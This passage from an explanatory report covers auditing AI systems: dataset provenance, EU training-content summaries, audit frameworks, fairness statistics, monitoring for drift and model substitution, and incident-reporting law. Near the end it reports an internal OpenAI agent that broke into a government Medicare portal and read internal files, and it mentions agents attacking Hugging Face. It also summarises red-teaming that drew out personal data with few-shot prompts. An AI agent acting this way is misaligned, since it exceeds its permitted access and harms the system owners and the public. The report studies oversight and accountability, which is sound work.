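The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine-learning researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators and original licences, then compared these licences with the ones listed on popular hosting sites (Longpre, Mahari et al., *The Data Provenance Initiative*, 2023). The sites omitted the licence for over 70% of datasets and had error rates above 50%. A vendor that relied on the download page could therefore break a licence unknowingly.

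The group's *Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined the terms of service and robots.txt files of 14,000 web domains that feed three large training collections. Site owners use robots.txt files to tell automated crawlers what they may collect. Within a year, restrictions had closed off about 5% of all the text in C4, one of the three collections, and more than 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4. The two kinds of notice often conflicted, so an auditor cannot establish a site owner's wishes from robots.txt alone. The date of a crawl also matters, because a crawl that complied with every notice in 2022 might not comply now.

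The best-known audits of content concern LAION-5B, a dataset of about 5.85 billion links to web images with their captions, which a German non-profit released in 2022. Developers trained early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane and colleagues (2023) ran an automatic hate-speech classifier over the captions of two related LAION datasets. The rate of hateful content was almost 12% higher in the larger one, which is evidence against the hope that larger datasets dilute bad material.

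In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse in the LAION-5B dataset. He found them by matching images against digital fingerprints of known abuse material and searching for similar images. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset, and in August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations. This did not change models already trained on the old data, and one of them, an early version of Stable Diffusion, stayed on the model-sharing site Hugging Face until that month.

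Nobody can inspect billions of images one at a time, and random sampling is little help with rare material. Thiel's suspected images were about one in 1.8 million, so a random sample of a million entries would more likely than not have contained none. His targeted search worked better, but fingerprints match only images that someone has already identified. Sampling works better for common problems. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong et al., 2025) examined roughly 0.1% of CommonPool, a web-scraped collection of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs, and still found identity documents and the résumés of real people. A sensible developer would use both methods and keep the lineage records needed to remove whatever they missed.

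### The EU's summaries of training content

Outsiders could carry out these audits because the datasets were public. Developers of the leading models keep theirs secret, and Article 53 of the AI Act requires them to publish only a summary. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) divides this summary into three sections: general information about the model and its data, a list of data sources, and how the developer handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content. The summary covers all stages of training, and the requirement applies to open-source models too.

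To protect trade secrets, the template requires less detail about some sources than others. Developers must name large public datasets, but can describe private ones in general terms if their existence is not publicly known. For scraped data, they must list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content (smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains). They report the amount of text as one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so one model in it could have been trained on 10,000 times as much text as another. Open Future, which had proposed its own template, objects in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission chose such ranges over precise figures for size and composition.

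OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) puts the amount of text in the top range, "more than 10 trillion tokens", and names one public dataset, Common Crawl, without the version. Where the template calls for domain names, the summary lists kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources". The Commission's notice allows a "summarised narrative form", which may be OpenAI's defence, but a footnote calls for actual names and gives "example.com" as the pattern. A publisher could not tell from the summary whether OpenAI had used its site.

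Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, turned the template into 242 checks of a summary's transparency and usefulness. In January 2026 they found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, and scored five documents from other projects and companies. The Swiss model family Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%, though Microsoft had not labelled its document as the legal summary. One researcher scored the documents and another checked the scores, so their full agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent scorers. The scores also depend on what a developer has to disclose. Bria AI, which used only licensed data, scored well partly because the template requires little information about such data.

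Many more summaries appeared around 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The AI Accountability Lab, where two of the three researchers work, had found 39 by 7 August. According to the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), none named the specific websites that the developer crawled. The lab's later tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has 80 summaries and lists 46 models without one. The second count is preliminary, and some of those models may share a summary with a related model. The tracker gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a C, and it gives both a D+ for usefulness.

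*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared the documentation of 39 models and found that companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice were no more open about training data than those that had not. Since January 2026, California has required developers to disclose a "high-level summary" of their training data. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists twelve items the summary must cover, including whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material, but notes that the law does not define how detailed it must be.

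*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), from researchers at Stanford, argues that data transparency policies often miss their aims because they take too little account of research on what makes disclosure effective. Stricter enforcement could at least get the domain names published. The AI Office can demand corrections and impose fines, but it will not check whether a developer used a particular work. For sites outside the published list, the European Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a given domain. Answering is voluntary, and the rightsholder has to trust the answer. An auditor with confidential access could search the full list of domains and publish only the answers, which would protect the trade secret and give the rightsholder an independently checked answer.

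## How a model audit is carried out

Good data and complete records do not guarantee a fair model. The city of Amsterdam built a system called Smart Check to help staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. The system's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical guide. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, describing an investigation of the system by three news organisations, reports that the city also followed emerging best practices. When tests showed bias, the city revised the model and tried it on live applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to the Fund.

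An auditor who read only the paperwork might well have passed Smart Check. Mökander describes a similar danger in safety auditing, where box-ticking can create a false sense of security that makes accidents more likely. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should at least be able to query the trained model, because its outputs are concrete evidence of how that system behaves. Auditors still need the documents to decide which tests to run, because they cannot test everything.

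### The five stages

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for a company's own auditors to follow before a product launches. It has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The paper illustrates them with two invented clients, one that wants photo booths to detect smiles and one that wants to screen families for child abuse.

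During scoping, the auditors establish what the system is for and which principles it has to meet. They read the product requirements, look at how similar systems have fared elsewhere, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. They do little work on the model itself at this stage. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the review, since developers may not notice their own assumptions.

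In the mapping stage, the auditors find out who built each part of the system and how the parts fit together, mostly through interviews. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences, so that they can test the worst risks first. At the hiring vendor, one entry might be that the software transcribing interviews makes more mistakes with some accents, and the scoring model then gives those applicants lower scores. In the child abuse example, a false alarm could separate a family that might have recovered, and a missed case could end in a child's death.

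**Artifact collection.** The auditors use a checklist to gather the documents that development should have produced, including datasheets for the data and a model card, which describes the model's intended use and its performance for different groups. If documents are missing, the auditors can write them or require the product team to do so. In the photo booth example, the documentation shows that about 78% of the people in the training images are 45 or younger, which is a good reason to test the detector on older faces.

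During testing, the auditors work through the ranked list of failures and try to provoke each one. They then rate each failure's risk as high, medium or low, based on its likelihood and severity.

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the first stage and agree with the engineers on a plan of repairs. For the photo booth, this might mean retraining on more varied faces and leaving the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on. The child abuse project might have to be cancelled. All the documents go into a "design history file", an idea from medical device regulation, so that someone can later reconstruct the key decisions.

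Raji and colleagues do not explain how a company should choose which systems to audit, and they give no threshold for how close the results for different groups must be.

### What later frameworks changed

Galdon Clavell and colleagues, at the audit firm Eticas, later defined how to turn a test result into a verdict. They use fixed thresholds to convert each measured rate into a severity from 0 to 5, and then convert the severity into a grade from A to E. They grade each risk by its worst result, because an average can hide that result.

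Another approach was to have outsiders carry out the audit. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) offer a prototype with an interview script, a grading rubric and a report template. They prefer "assurance" to "audit" because "audit" suggests to them a punitive check after release, though they describe a structured examination that ends in a rating.

The assessor first identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and the communities affected. The assessor interviews them about every stage from the original idea to monitoring, and collects data, code, models and documents. The assessor uses a rubric of 41 topics and grades each one twice, once for the process the team followed and once for the outcome. The four grades range from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

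The overall rating also runs from 1 to 4, and a 1 means the assessor did not get enough access to judge. Since the weakest grade decides the result, a single "lagging" among the 82 grades limits the system to a 2, meaning it falls short of baseline expectations. This prevents a vendor from offsetting an untested model with excellent paperwork. But a vendor with one poorly documented stage gets the same overall rating as one that did almost everything badly, so a reader needs to see the individual grades.

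Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two real systems: a tool for tagging business documents, which a large private firm had already retired, and a tool for allocating housing assistance, which a public agency was still testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. They learned that the firm's leaders had pushed for the tagging tool mainly to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. An end-user of the housing tool wanted information about its effects on people but had no way to get it.

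These findings are useful, but the trial tested only half of the method. Kim and colleagues collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system, so they could not check outcomes directly. An assessor who applied their rules strictly would presumably have had to give both systems a 1. They had also used the first system to design the rubric, so that system is a weak test of it.

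Six experts then saw a short presentation and mostly thought the framework comprehensive and easy to learn. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance. The consultancy PwC, which sells such assurance, sponsors the university centre that helped fund the work.

### Techniques and the access they need

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists the techniques that become possible at each level of access. The table below draws partly on that list.

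| Technique | Least access needed | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and subgroup tests | Black-box, plus test data labelled by group | Accuracy overall and for each group | Misses faults outside the test set |
| Paired inputs | Black-box | Whether changing one attribute changes the score | Covers only the attributes chosen |
| Simulated users | Black-box | Faults that build up over a whole session | Real users may behave differently |
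| Red-teaming | Black-box, but white-box for the strongest attacks | That a failure can happen | Says little about how often it happens in ordinary use |
| Examination of internals | White-box | How the model reaches an output, and what abilities it hides | Results can be hard to interpret |
| Checks on the developer's tests | The developer's code, data and records | Whether reported results hold up | Depends on what the developer hands over |

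A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or cases with known answers. Its results are easy to compare between models, but a developer who knows the cases can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The cases may also be in the training data. An auditor should therefore keep some cases private.

Some models give slightly different scores to identical inputs, so an auditor who submits paired applications should include some exact duplicates to measure this variation. A model that ignores names could still penalise women through career breaks or membership of a women's sports club, so each of these needs its own pairs.

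Auditors can extend the idea to a whole session by simulating users. A script or another AI model plays an applicant who fills in the form, sits the interview and answers follow-up questions. Raji and colleagues suggest a simpler version for the child abuse tool, in which auditors run the tool on varied user profiles and look for biased associations with race or social class.

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the system fail. Galdon Clavell and colleagues use published results for an early version of GPT-4 to show why the amount of effort matters. The testers put email addresses into the model's context and tried to get it to reveal them. The disclosure rate was 0% when they asked directly, 51% after they gave one example of a model disclosing such data, and 84% after three examples. A company that saw only the average of these rates, 45%, would not learn that the model resists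 a casual attempt or that it fails against a slightly more determined one.

White-box access makes attacks stronger because the auditor can compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output. Software can then use the gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, while a black-box tester has to rely more on guesswork. The auditor can also look for the internal mechanisms behind a decision, or fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether harmful abilities emerge that ordinary prompts did not reveal. The developer can allow all this without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights.

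An auditor checking the developer's own tests can start by rerunning a few with the original code. It also helps to ask for every run, including unpublished ones, and to confirm that the tested version is the one on sale. The auditor can use internal results to find areas the developer has not examined. Casper and colleagues accept that black-box queries are useful, so they do not really contradict *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which calls black-box access a minimum.

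### A bias audit in numbers

Suppose the hiring system selected 200 of 400 men and 60 of 200 women. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.60. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing rule of thumb, US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. New York City's bias-audit law also uses impact ratios.

The ratio measures the size of the gap but not whether chance could explain it. To check, the auditor assumes that men and women had the same chance of selection and calculates how likely a gap this large would be. Overall, the system selected 260 of 600 people, or 43.3%. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance gap between groups of these sizes, is √(0.433 × 0.567 × (1/400 + 1/200)), or about 0.043. The actual gap is 0.20, or about 4.7 standard errors (the z-score). A gap at least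 this large would occur by chance about three times in a million.

Now suppose a small employer uses the same system, which selects 10 of 20 men and 3 of 10 women.

| | Large employer | Small employer |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 200 of 400 | 10 of 20 |
| Women selected | 60 of 200 | 3 of 10 |
| Impact ratio | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.48 to 0.76 | 0.21 to 1.70 |
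| z | 4.7 | 1.0 |

At the large employer, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The whole interval is also below 0.80, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall against the benchmark either. But the auditor cannot yet say that the model treats equally qualified women worse, because more women may have applied for the jobs with the fewest vacancies. Paired inputs or a breakdown by job would help to settle this. The ratio also does not prove that the employer broke the law, because an employer can defend a selection method by showing that the job requires it.

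At the small employer, the auditor can conclude very little. The same method gives a probability of about 30% that a gap this large would occur by chance, and an exact test, which is more reliable for small numbers, gives 44%. Selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.80. It would also be wrong to report that the system is fair, because the interval includes ratios far below 0.60. The auditor should pool data from several similar employers or test the model directly.

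In very large samples, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If the system selected 50% of 40,000 men and 47.5% of 20,000 women, z would be about 5.8, but the ratio of women's selection rate to men's would be 0.95. The difference would almost certainly be real but might not matter, so an auditor should report both z and the ratio.

The four-fifths rule may soon lose its federal basis, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies adopted in 1978. On 16 October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sent a final rule for review that would rescind the interpretive parts of its version, as reported in National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). These parts probably include the guidance on identifying adverse impact. Employers could still face disparate impact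 claims, because liability comes from the Civil Rights Act. A separate proposal to end the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements could cause auditors more trouble, because they could not calculate an impact ratio without records of applicants' sex and ethnicity.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Suppose assessors also judge who was qualified for the jobs at the large employer. They find that half of the men and a quarter of the women were qualified.

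| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people selected | 180 of 200 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Unqualified people selected | 20 of 200 (10%) | 15 of 150 (10%) |
| All people selected | 200 of 400 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Share of those selected who were qualified | 90% | 75% |

This system fails on the impact ratio. Its error rates are the same for men and women, since a qualified woman has the same chance of selection as a qualified man, and an unqualified woman has the same chance as an unqualified man. It also fails on the measure in the last row, because a larger share of the selected women than of the selected men are unqualified.

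Improving one measure can worsen another. To reach an impact ratio of 0.80, the system would have to select 20 more women. Only five qualified women remain, so at least 15 of the 20 would be unqualified, and the share of unqualified women selected would double to 20%.

The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified people selected and *f* the share of unqualified people selected. The share of selected people who are qualified is *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups and the system makes any false selections, this share is lower for the group with the lower *p*. A perfect model would avoid this difference but would still fail the four-fifths rule here, because it would select 50% of the men and 25% of the women.

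Verma and colleagues cite an audit by the news organisation ProPublica that found racial bias in COMPAS, a system that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica compared error rates and found that black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have received a high-risk score. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. The two sides were using different measures, so both could be right about the numbers.

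Auditors cannot use statistics to decide which measure should count. Raji and colleagues similarly say that whether to give more weight to false positives or false negatives depends on the organisation's values. In hiring, the choice also depends heavily on how far people trust the assessors. If the assessors undervalued women, more than 50 of the women were actually qualified, and the error rates are less equal than they appear. Even when the parties have agreed on a measure in advance, the auditor should report the others too and explain where the judgements of "qualified" came from.

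### Models with no single use

In the audits described so far, the auditor knows what the system is for. Raji and colleagues note that the same algorithm might be used to identify cats or tumours, with drastically different risks. A general-purpose language model can write poems, screen job applicants and explain chemistry, and its developer cannot list everything customers will do with it.

The auditor then has to choose what to test. They can pick a few important uses, such as ranking résumés, and audit the model for each. This makes it possible to calculate an impact ratio again, but the ratio applies only to the task, instructions and applicants tested. The auditor can also start from possible harms, such as leaking personal data or helping someone make a weapon, and look for ways to cause them in any use. Most audits of such models probably need both approaches.

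A model can pass an audit and still produce harmful outputs. If an auditor samples 3,000 typical conversations and finds nothing harmful, the true rate of harmful conversations could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. For a service that handles ten million conversations a day, that would be 10,000 harmful ones a day. This limit holds only if the sample resembles real use, which includes people trying to misuse the model, who do not behave like typical users.

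When testing for dangerous abilities, the auditor has to consider how hard the testers tried to draw them out. In the email test, just three examples raised the result from 0% to 84%. Fine-tuning gives a better idea of what a determined person could get out of the model. It matters most if the developer plans to publish the weights, because anyone could then fine-tune the model. The auditor should also test the model with and without the filters that block harmful requests and answers. A black-box tester cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter intervened, and so does not know what would happen if someone got around the filter.

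Frameworks designed for a single use need changes too. One expert interviewed by Kim and colleagues found their prototype less applicable to general-purpose systems. Others suggested adding a role for "integrators", or skipping some stages, when a company builds on another company's model. The hiring vendor, for instance, could not answer questions about how a language model developer collected its training data.

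### What an audit report must contain

Readers of an audit report need enough detail to judge how far to rely on it. The template from Kim and colleagues is a good starting point. It covers the system and the date, the people interviewed, the material reviewed, and the separate responsibilities of the organisation and the assessor. It also includes an opinion on the whole system and on each stage, the basis for that opinion, and recommended improvements. The template states that assessors must be independent, but it has no line for who paid them, and readers would want to know that.

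Casper and colleagues argue that an audit report should clearly state the auditor's access and methods. A finding of no dangerous abilities is stronger evidence if the auditor fine-tuned the model to look for them than if the auditor only ran black-box queries for a week. The report should also give the exact model version, settings and any filters tested, since a customer may be using a different combination.

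The audit report also needs to state the criteria and thresholds, and who chose them. Eticas discloses its thresholds for leaks of personal data as a worked example, but not its calibration for other risks. A customer who saw only a grade of C for one of those other risks could not tell what failure rate it represented. Galdon Clavell and colleagues' scheme shows gaps well, because it lists each known way a risk can arise, even those without a test, so anyone can see what the auditor left out. For example, the scheme currently has no test for the leak of one customer's data to another, but still lists it.

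For the hiring system, the main finding might read: "Version 4.2 selected women at 0.60 times the rate of men among 600 applicants to one employer between March and May (95% interval 0.48 to 0.76). Error rates were equal, according to the employer's own assessors. We could query the model but not inspect its training data, and we did not test for disability bias." A lawyer, an applicant or a rival auditor could use a finding this specific. The vendor may release version 4.3 the following week, so the report should also list which changes would require a new audit.

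## Monitoring compliance after a system is released

An audit of version 4.2 of a hiring system may be of little use in judging the system a customer uses six months later, even if the vendor has not released version 4.3, because many changes never get a version number. The supplier of the underlying language model may update it. An engineer may reword the prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with each application), loosen a filter or connect a different transcription tool. Applicants may also learn that certain phrases raise their scores. More of them will then use those phrases, and a high score will mean less even though the software has not changed.

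Brundage and colleagues think that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose attaching explicit conditions to each finding, so that the finding lapses automatically when a condition no longer holds. Between periodic audits, a major release or a serious incident would trigger a new review, and software would continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as a system's configuration.

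### The monitoring cycle

Suppose the vendor has to ensure that its hiring system does not disadvantage women. Monitoring that requirement takes eight steps:

1. The vendor keeps an inventory of every system in use, with its version, prompt, filters, tools, customers and a responsible manager.
2. Compliance staff turn the requirement into measurable checks. These might be a monthly impact ratio for each employer and a weekly run of 500 paired applications.
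3. The system logs what the checks need, including the version, the input, the score and the recruiter's decision.
4. The vendor sets thresholds in advance, such as an impact ratio below 0.80 in any month with at least 100 female applicants.
5. When a result crosses a threshold, software alerts a named person, who has a deadline to respond.
6. That person investigates whether the cause is chance, a broken data feed, a change in who applies or a change in the model.
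7. The vendor corrects the fault, perhaps by going back to the previous version, and repeats the failed check. It also asks employers to reconsider the applicants affected.
8. Managers report serious or repeated failures to the board and, where the law requires it, to a regulator. Internal auditors later look at a sample of closed alerts to see whether staff had good reasons for closing them.

The second step is often the hardest. Galdon Clavell and colleagues note that regulations offer limited guidance on how to break "accuracy" or "fairness" down into testable criteria. But one check can serve several sets of rules, since the researchers link leaks of personal data to seven outside frameworks. They add that in regulated settings a single leak of identifying data may be serious whatever the rate, so the vendor should set the alert to go off at the first leak.

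### A drift check that raises no alarm

A common measure of drift is the population stability index (PSI), which became popular in credit scoring. It compares each group's share of cases at the time of the audit, *e*, with its share now, *a*, and adds up (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*) over all groups. By custom, a total below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 calls for a closer look, and anything higher means a major shift.

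| Applicants | Share at audit | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No career break | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Short career break | 30% | 30% | 0.000 |
| Long career break | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

The index is about 0.06, which is too low to trigger an alarm, although the share of applicants with long career breaks has grown by half. Suppose the model wrongly rejects 20% of qualified people with long breaks and 5% of other qualified people. If long breaks are as common among qualified applicants as among the rest, wrongful rejections rise from 800 to 950 per 10,000 qualified applicants. People with long breaks account for 400 of the original 800 and 600 of the 950.

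A small group's share can change even more without triggering an alarm. If women aged 55 and over went from 2% of applicants to 6%, the population stability index (PSI) for two groups, these women and everyone else, would be only about 0.05.

The index also does not account for sample size. A shift as large as the one in the table would occur by chance about one time in five with 50 recent applicants, but almost never with 5,000.

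The biggest gap is that a PSI calculated on inputs doesn't measure the model's behaviour. A bad update could double the error rate for people with long breaks, and the index would stay at zero as long as the same kinds of people applied. The vendor can also calculate the index on scores, but this can miss cases where some people's scores rise while others' fall. The vendor would do better to set separate alarms for each group's share and error rate. It should also keep the audit-date figures as the baseline, because it may never notice a slow change if it resets the baseline every month.

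### Is it still the same model?

The employer also needs to know whether the system still runs on the language model that the auditor tested. To save money or cope with heavy traffic, the company hosting the model could send some requests to a smaller model or to a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely.

Outsiders find it hard to detect when a host substitutes another model for the one it advertises. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several detection methods in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. When asked to identify themselves, models named at most their family and developer, and a hidden instruction from the host could often change even that. Classifiers trained to distinguish a model's text from that of its quantised copy were right only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each piece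 of text, give stronger evidence, but in March 2025 several hosts, including Anthropic, did not provide them. A dishonest host can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) makes an audit harder for hosts to recognise by using natural questions, each only once. But honest hosts differ in their settings, such as how much randomness they allow, and these differences can lead a test to indicate wrongly that a host has substituted another model.

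*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test meant to distinguish a change of settings from the use of another model. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how improbable each of the host's answers is under it. A change of settings shifts these values across the whole batch, so the auditor first adjusts for any common shift and then counts the answers that remain very improbable, since these may come from another model.

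In trials on 26 honest services offering two open-weight models, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The trials also simulated hosts that secretly replaced 10% of answers. With 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, *API-TAIL* caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The rank-based test, recalibrated to tolerate the same range of honest settings, caught none of it in the two settings where the tests were compared. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, *API-TAIL* caught the substitution only 7% of the time, even when the host replaced a quarter of the answers.

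This test requires the advertised model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, though an auditor with secure white-box access could. It is also designed to tolerate default prompts and some quantised copies, either of which might alter the hiring scores. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) is aimed at closed services and uses only the reasoning summaries that users can see.

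Trusted hardware would be a more reliable solution. These processors have a sealed area that can prove which model they have loaded. Cai and colleagues consider this promising, but it works only if the host adopts it.

### Duties to log, monitor and report

The EU AI Act will require several steps of the monitoring cycle for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act prescribes specific log entries only for remote biometric identification, so the hiring vendor has to decide what to record. Other articles require the vendor and the employer to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

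Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after sale, and to use the data to check that the system still complies. Much of this data will have to come from customers, so the provider should settle access to it in the sales contract.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Discrimination by a hiring system could fall into the last category. The provider must report an incident once it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. It can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system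 in a way that could obscure the cause.

California and New York have separate reporting rules for frontier developers.

| Law | What to report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disrupted critical infrastructure | In practice, 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
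| California, SB-53 | Critical safety incidents with frontier models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents with frontier models | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | 1 January 2027 |

Articles 12 and 72 take effect for high-risk systems on the same dates as Article 73. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate EU duty to report serious incidents without undue delay.

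California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to evade controls if the deception clearly makes a catastrophe more likely.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, and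 read internal files.

The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told Information Age that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and that the agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

The monitoring failed more seriously. OpenAI learned of the June intrusion only in August, so either no alert went off at the time or nobody acted on one. It evidently had records of what the agent did, because it found the intrusion in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The Australian side also missed the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why.

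OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but OpenAI did not notify Services Australia until 10 September. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI emailed the notice to a mailbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

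Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* reports that an earlier audit by the national audit office (ANAO) rated Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". The agency agreed to ten recommendations, according to ANAO.

The reporting laws in the table would probably not have helped. The agent was an internal research tool, not a high-risk product on the EU market, and California's definition of a loss of control requires death or injury, neither of which occurred. Even if California's 15-day limit had applied, it would have started when the incident was discovered in August. OpenAI would have missed it by about two weeks, but the nearly eight weeks before the discovery would not have counted. A deadline that starts at discovery gives a company with poor monitoring more time, so the law also needs to require adequate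 monitoring.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in unexpected ways. He said this had allowed OpenAI to notify New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours, as reported in Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). That would be a large improvement, though the account is the company's own.

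At the time of the OpenAI breach, AI companies could decide whether to tell Australia about such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this, according to Jose's Reuters report *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On 10 November Albanese announced that reporting would become mandatory, and his government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. The official recommendation is weaker, asking the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

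### The costs of continuous auditing

The Medicare case is a good argument for automated monitoring, since no annual audit would have caught the intrusion in June, and people could not have read billions of runs. But at that scale, even a detector that wrongly flags one run in a million would produce thousands of false alerts. False alerts are also a problem for smaller operations. A daily substitution test with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag an honest host about 18 times a year. If the vendor waited for two alarms in a row, this would fall to about one a year, assuming false alarms are independent, but the vendor would learn of a real substitution at least a day later.

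Some checks produce almost no false alarms. Software can compare the prompt, filters and version in use with those the auditor examined, and report any difference. The vendor should start with these checks because they need few resources and catch many of the changes that make a finding out of date.

Monitoring also affects privacy. According to the same Infobae report, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites. That finding is useful, but such a search is possible only if a company keeps its records and lets staff or software read them. The employer could use a log of how long recruiters spend on each application to check whether they really review low scores, but managers could also use it to rank recruiters by speed. The vendor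 can reduce these risks by replacing names with codes, limiting who can read the logs, and deleting them once the legal retention period ends.

Companies may end up monitoring whatever is easiest to log. For example, the vendor of a system that scores job applicants can easily count how often recruiters overrule it, but a rate of 2% could mean that the scores are good or that recruiters accept them unchecked. The vendor cannot log whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well. A recruiter who has not seen the scores could reassess 50 rejected applications every quarter. This would be slow and somewhat subjective, but it would provide evidence about wrongful rejections that the logs lack.

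## Independent audits of the whole company

A company that monitors its own systems also decides what outsiders learn about the results. For example, nobody can check OpenAI's claims about its new internet alarm by using ChatGPT, because the alarm runs inside the company.

Brundage and colleagues want independent experts to check such claims, using non-public information that the developer shares in confidence. They call this "frontier AI auditing". The auditors would also assess the developer's systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would frame their conclusions around the whole company, even when an audit examined only part of it.

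### Why publication and self-assessment fall short

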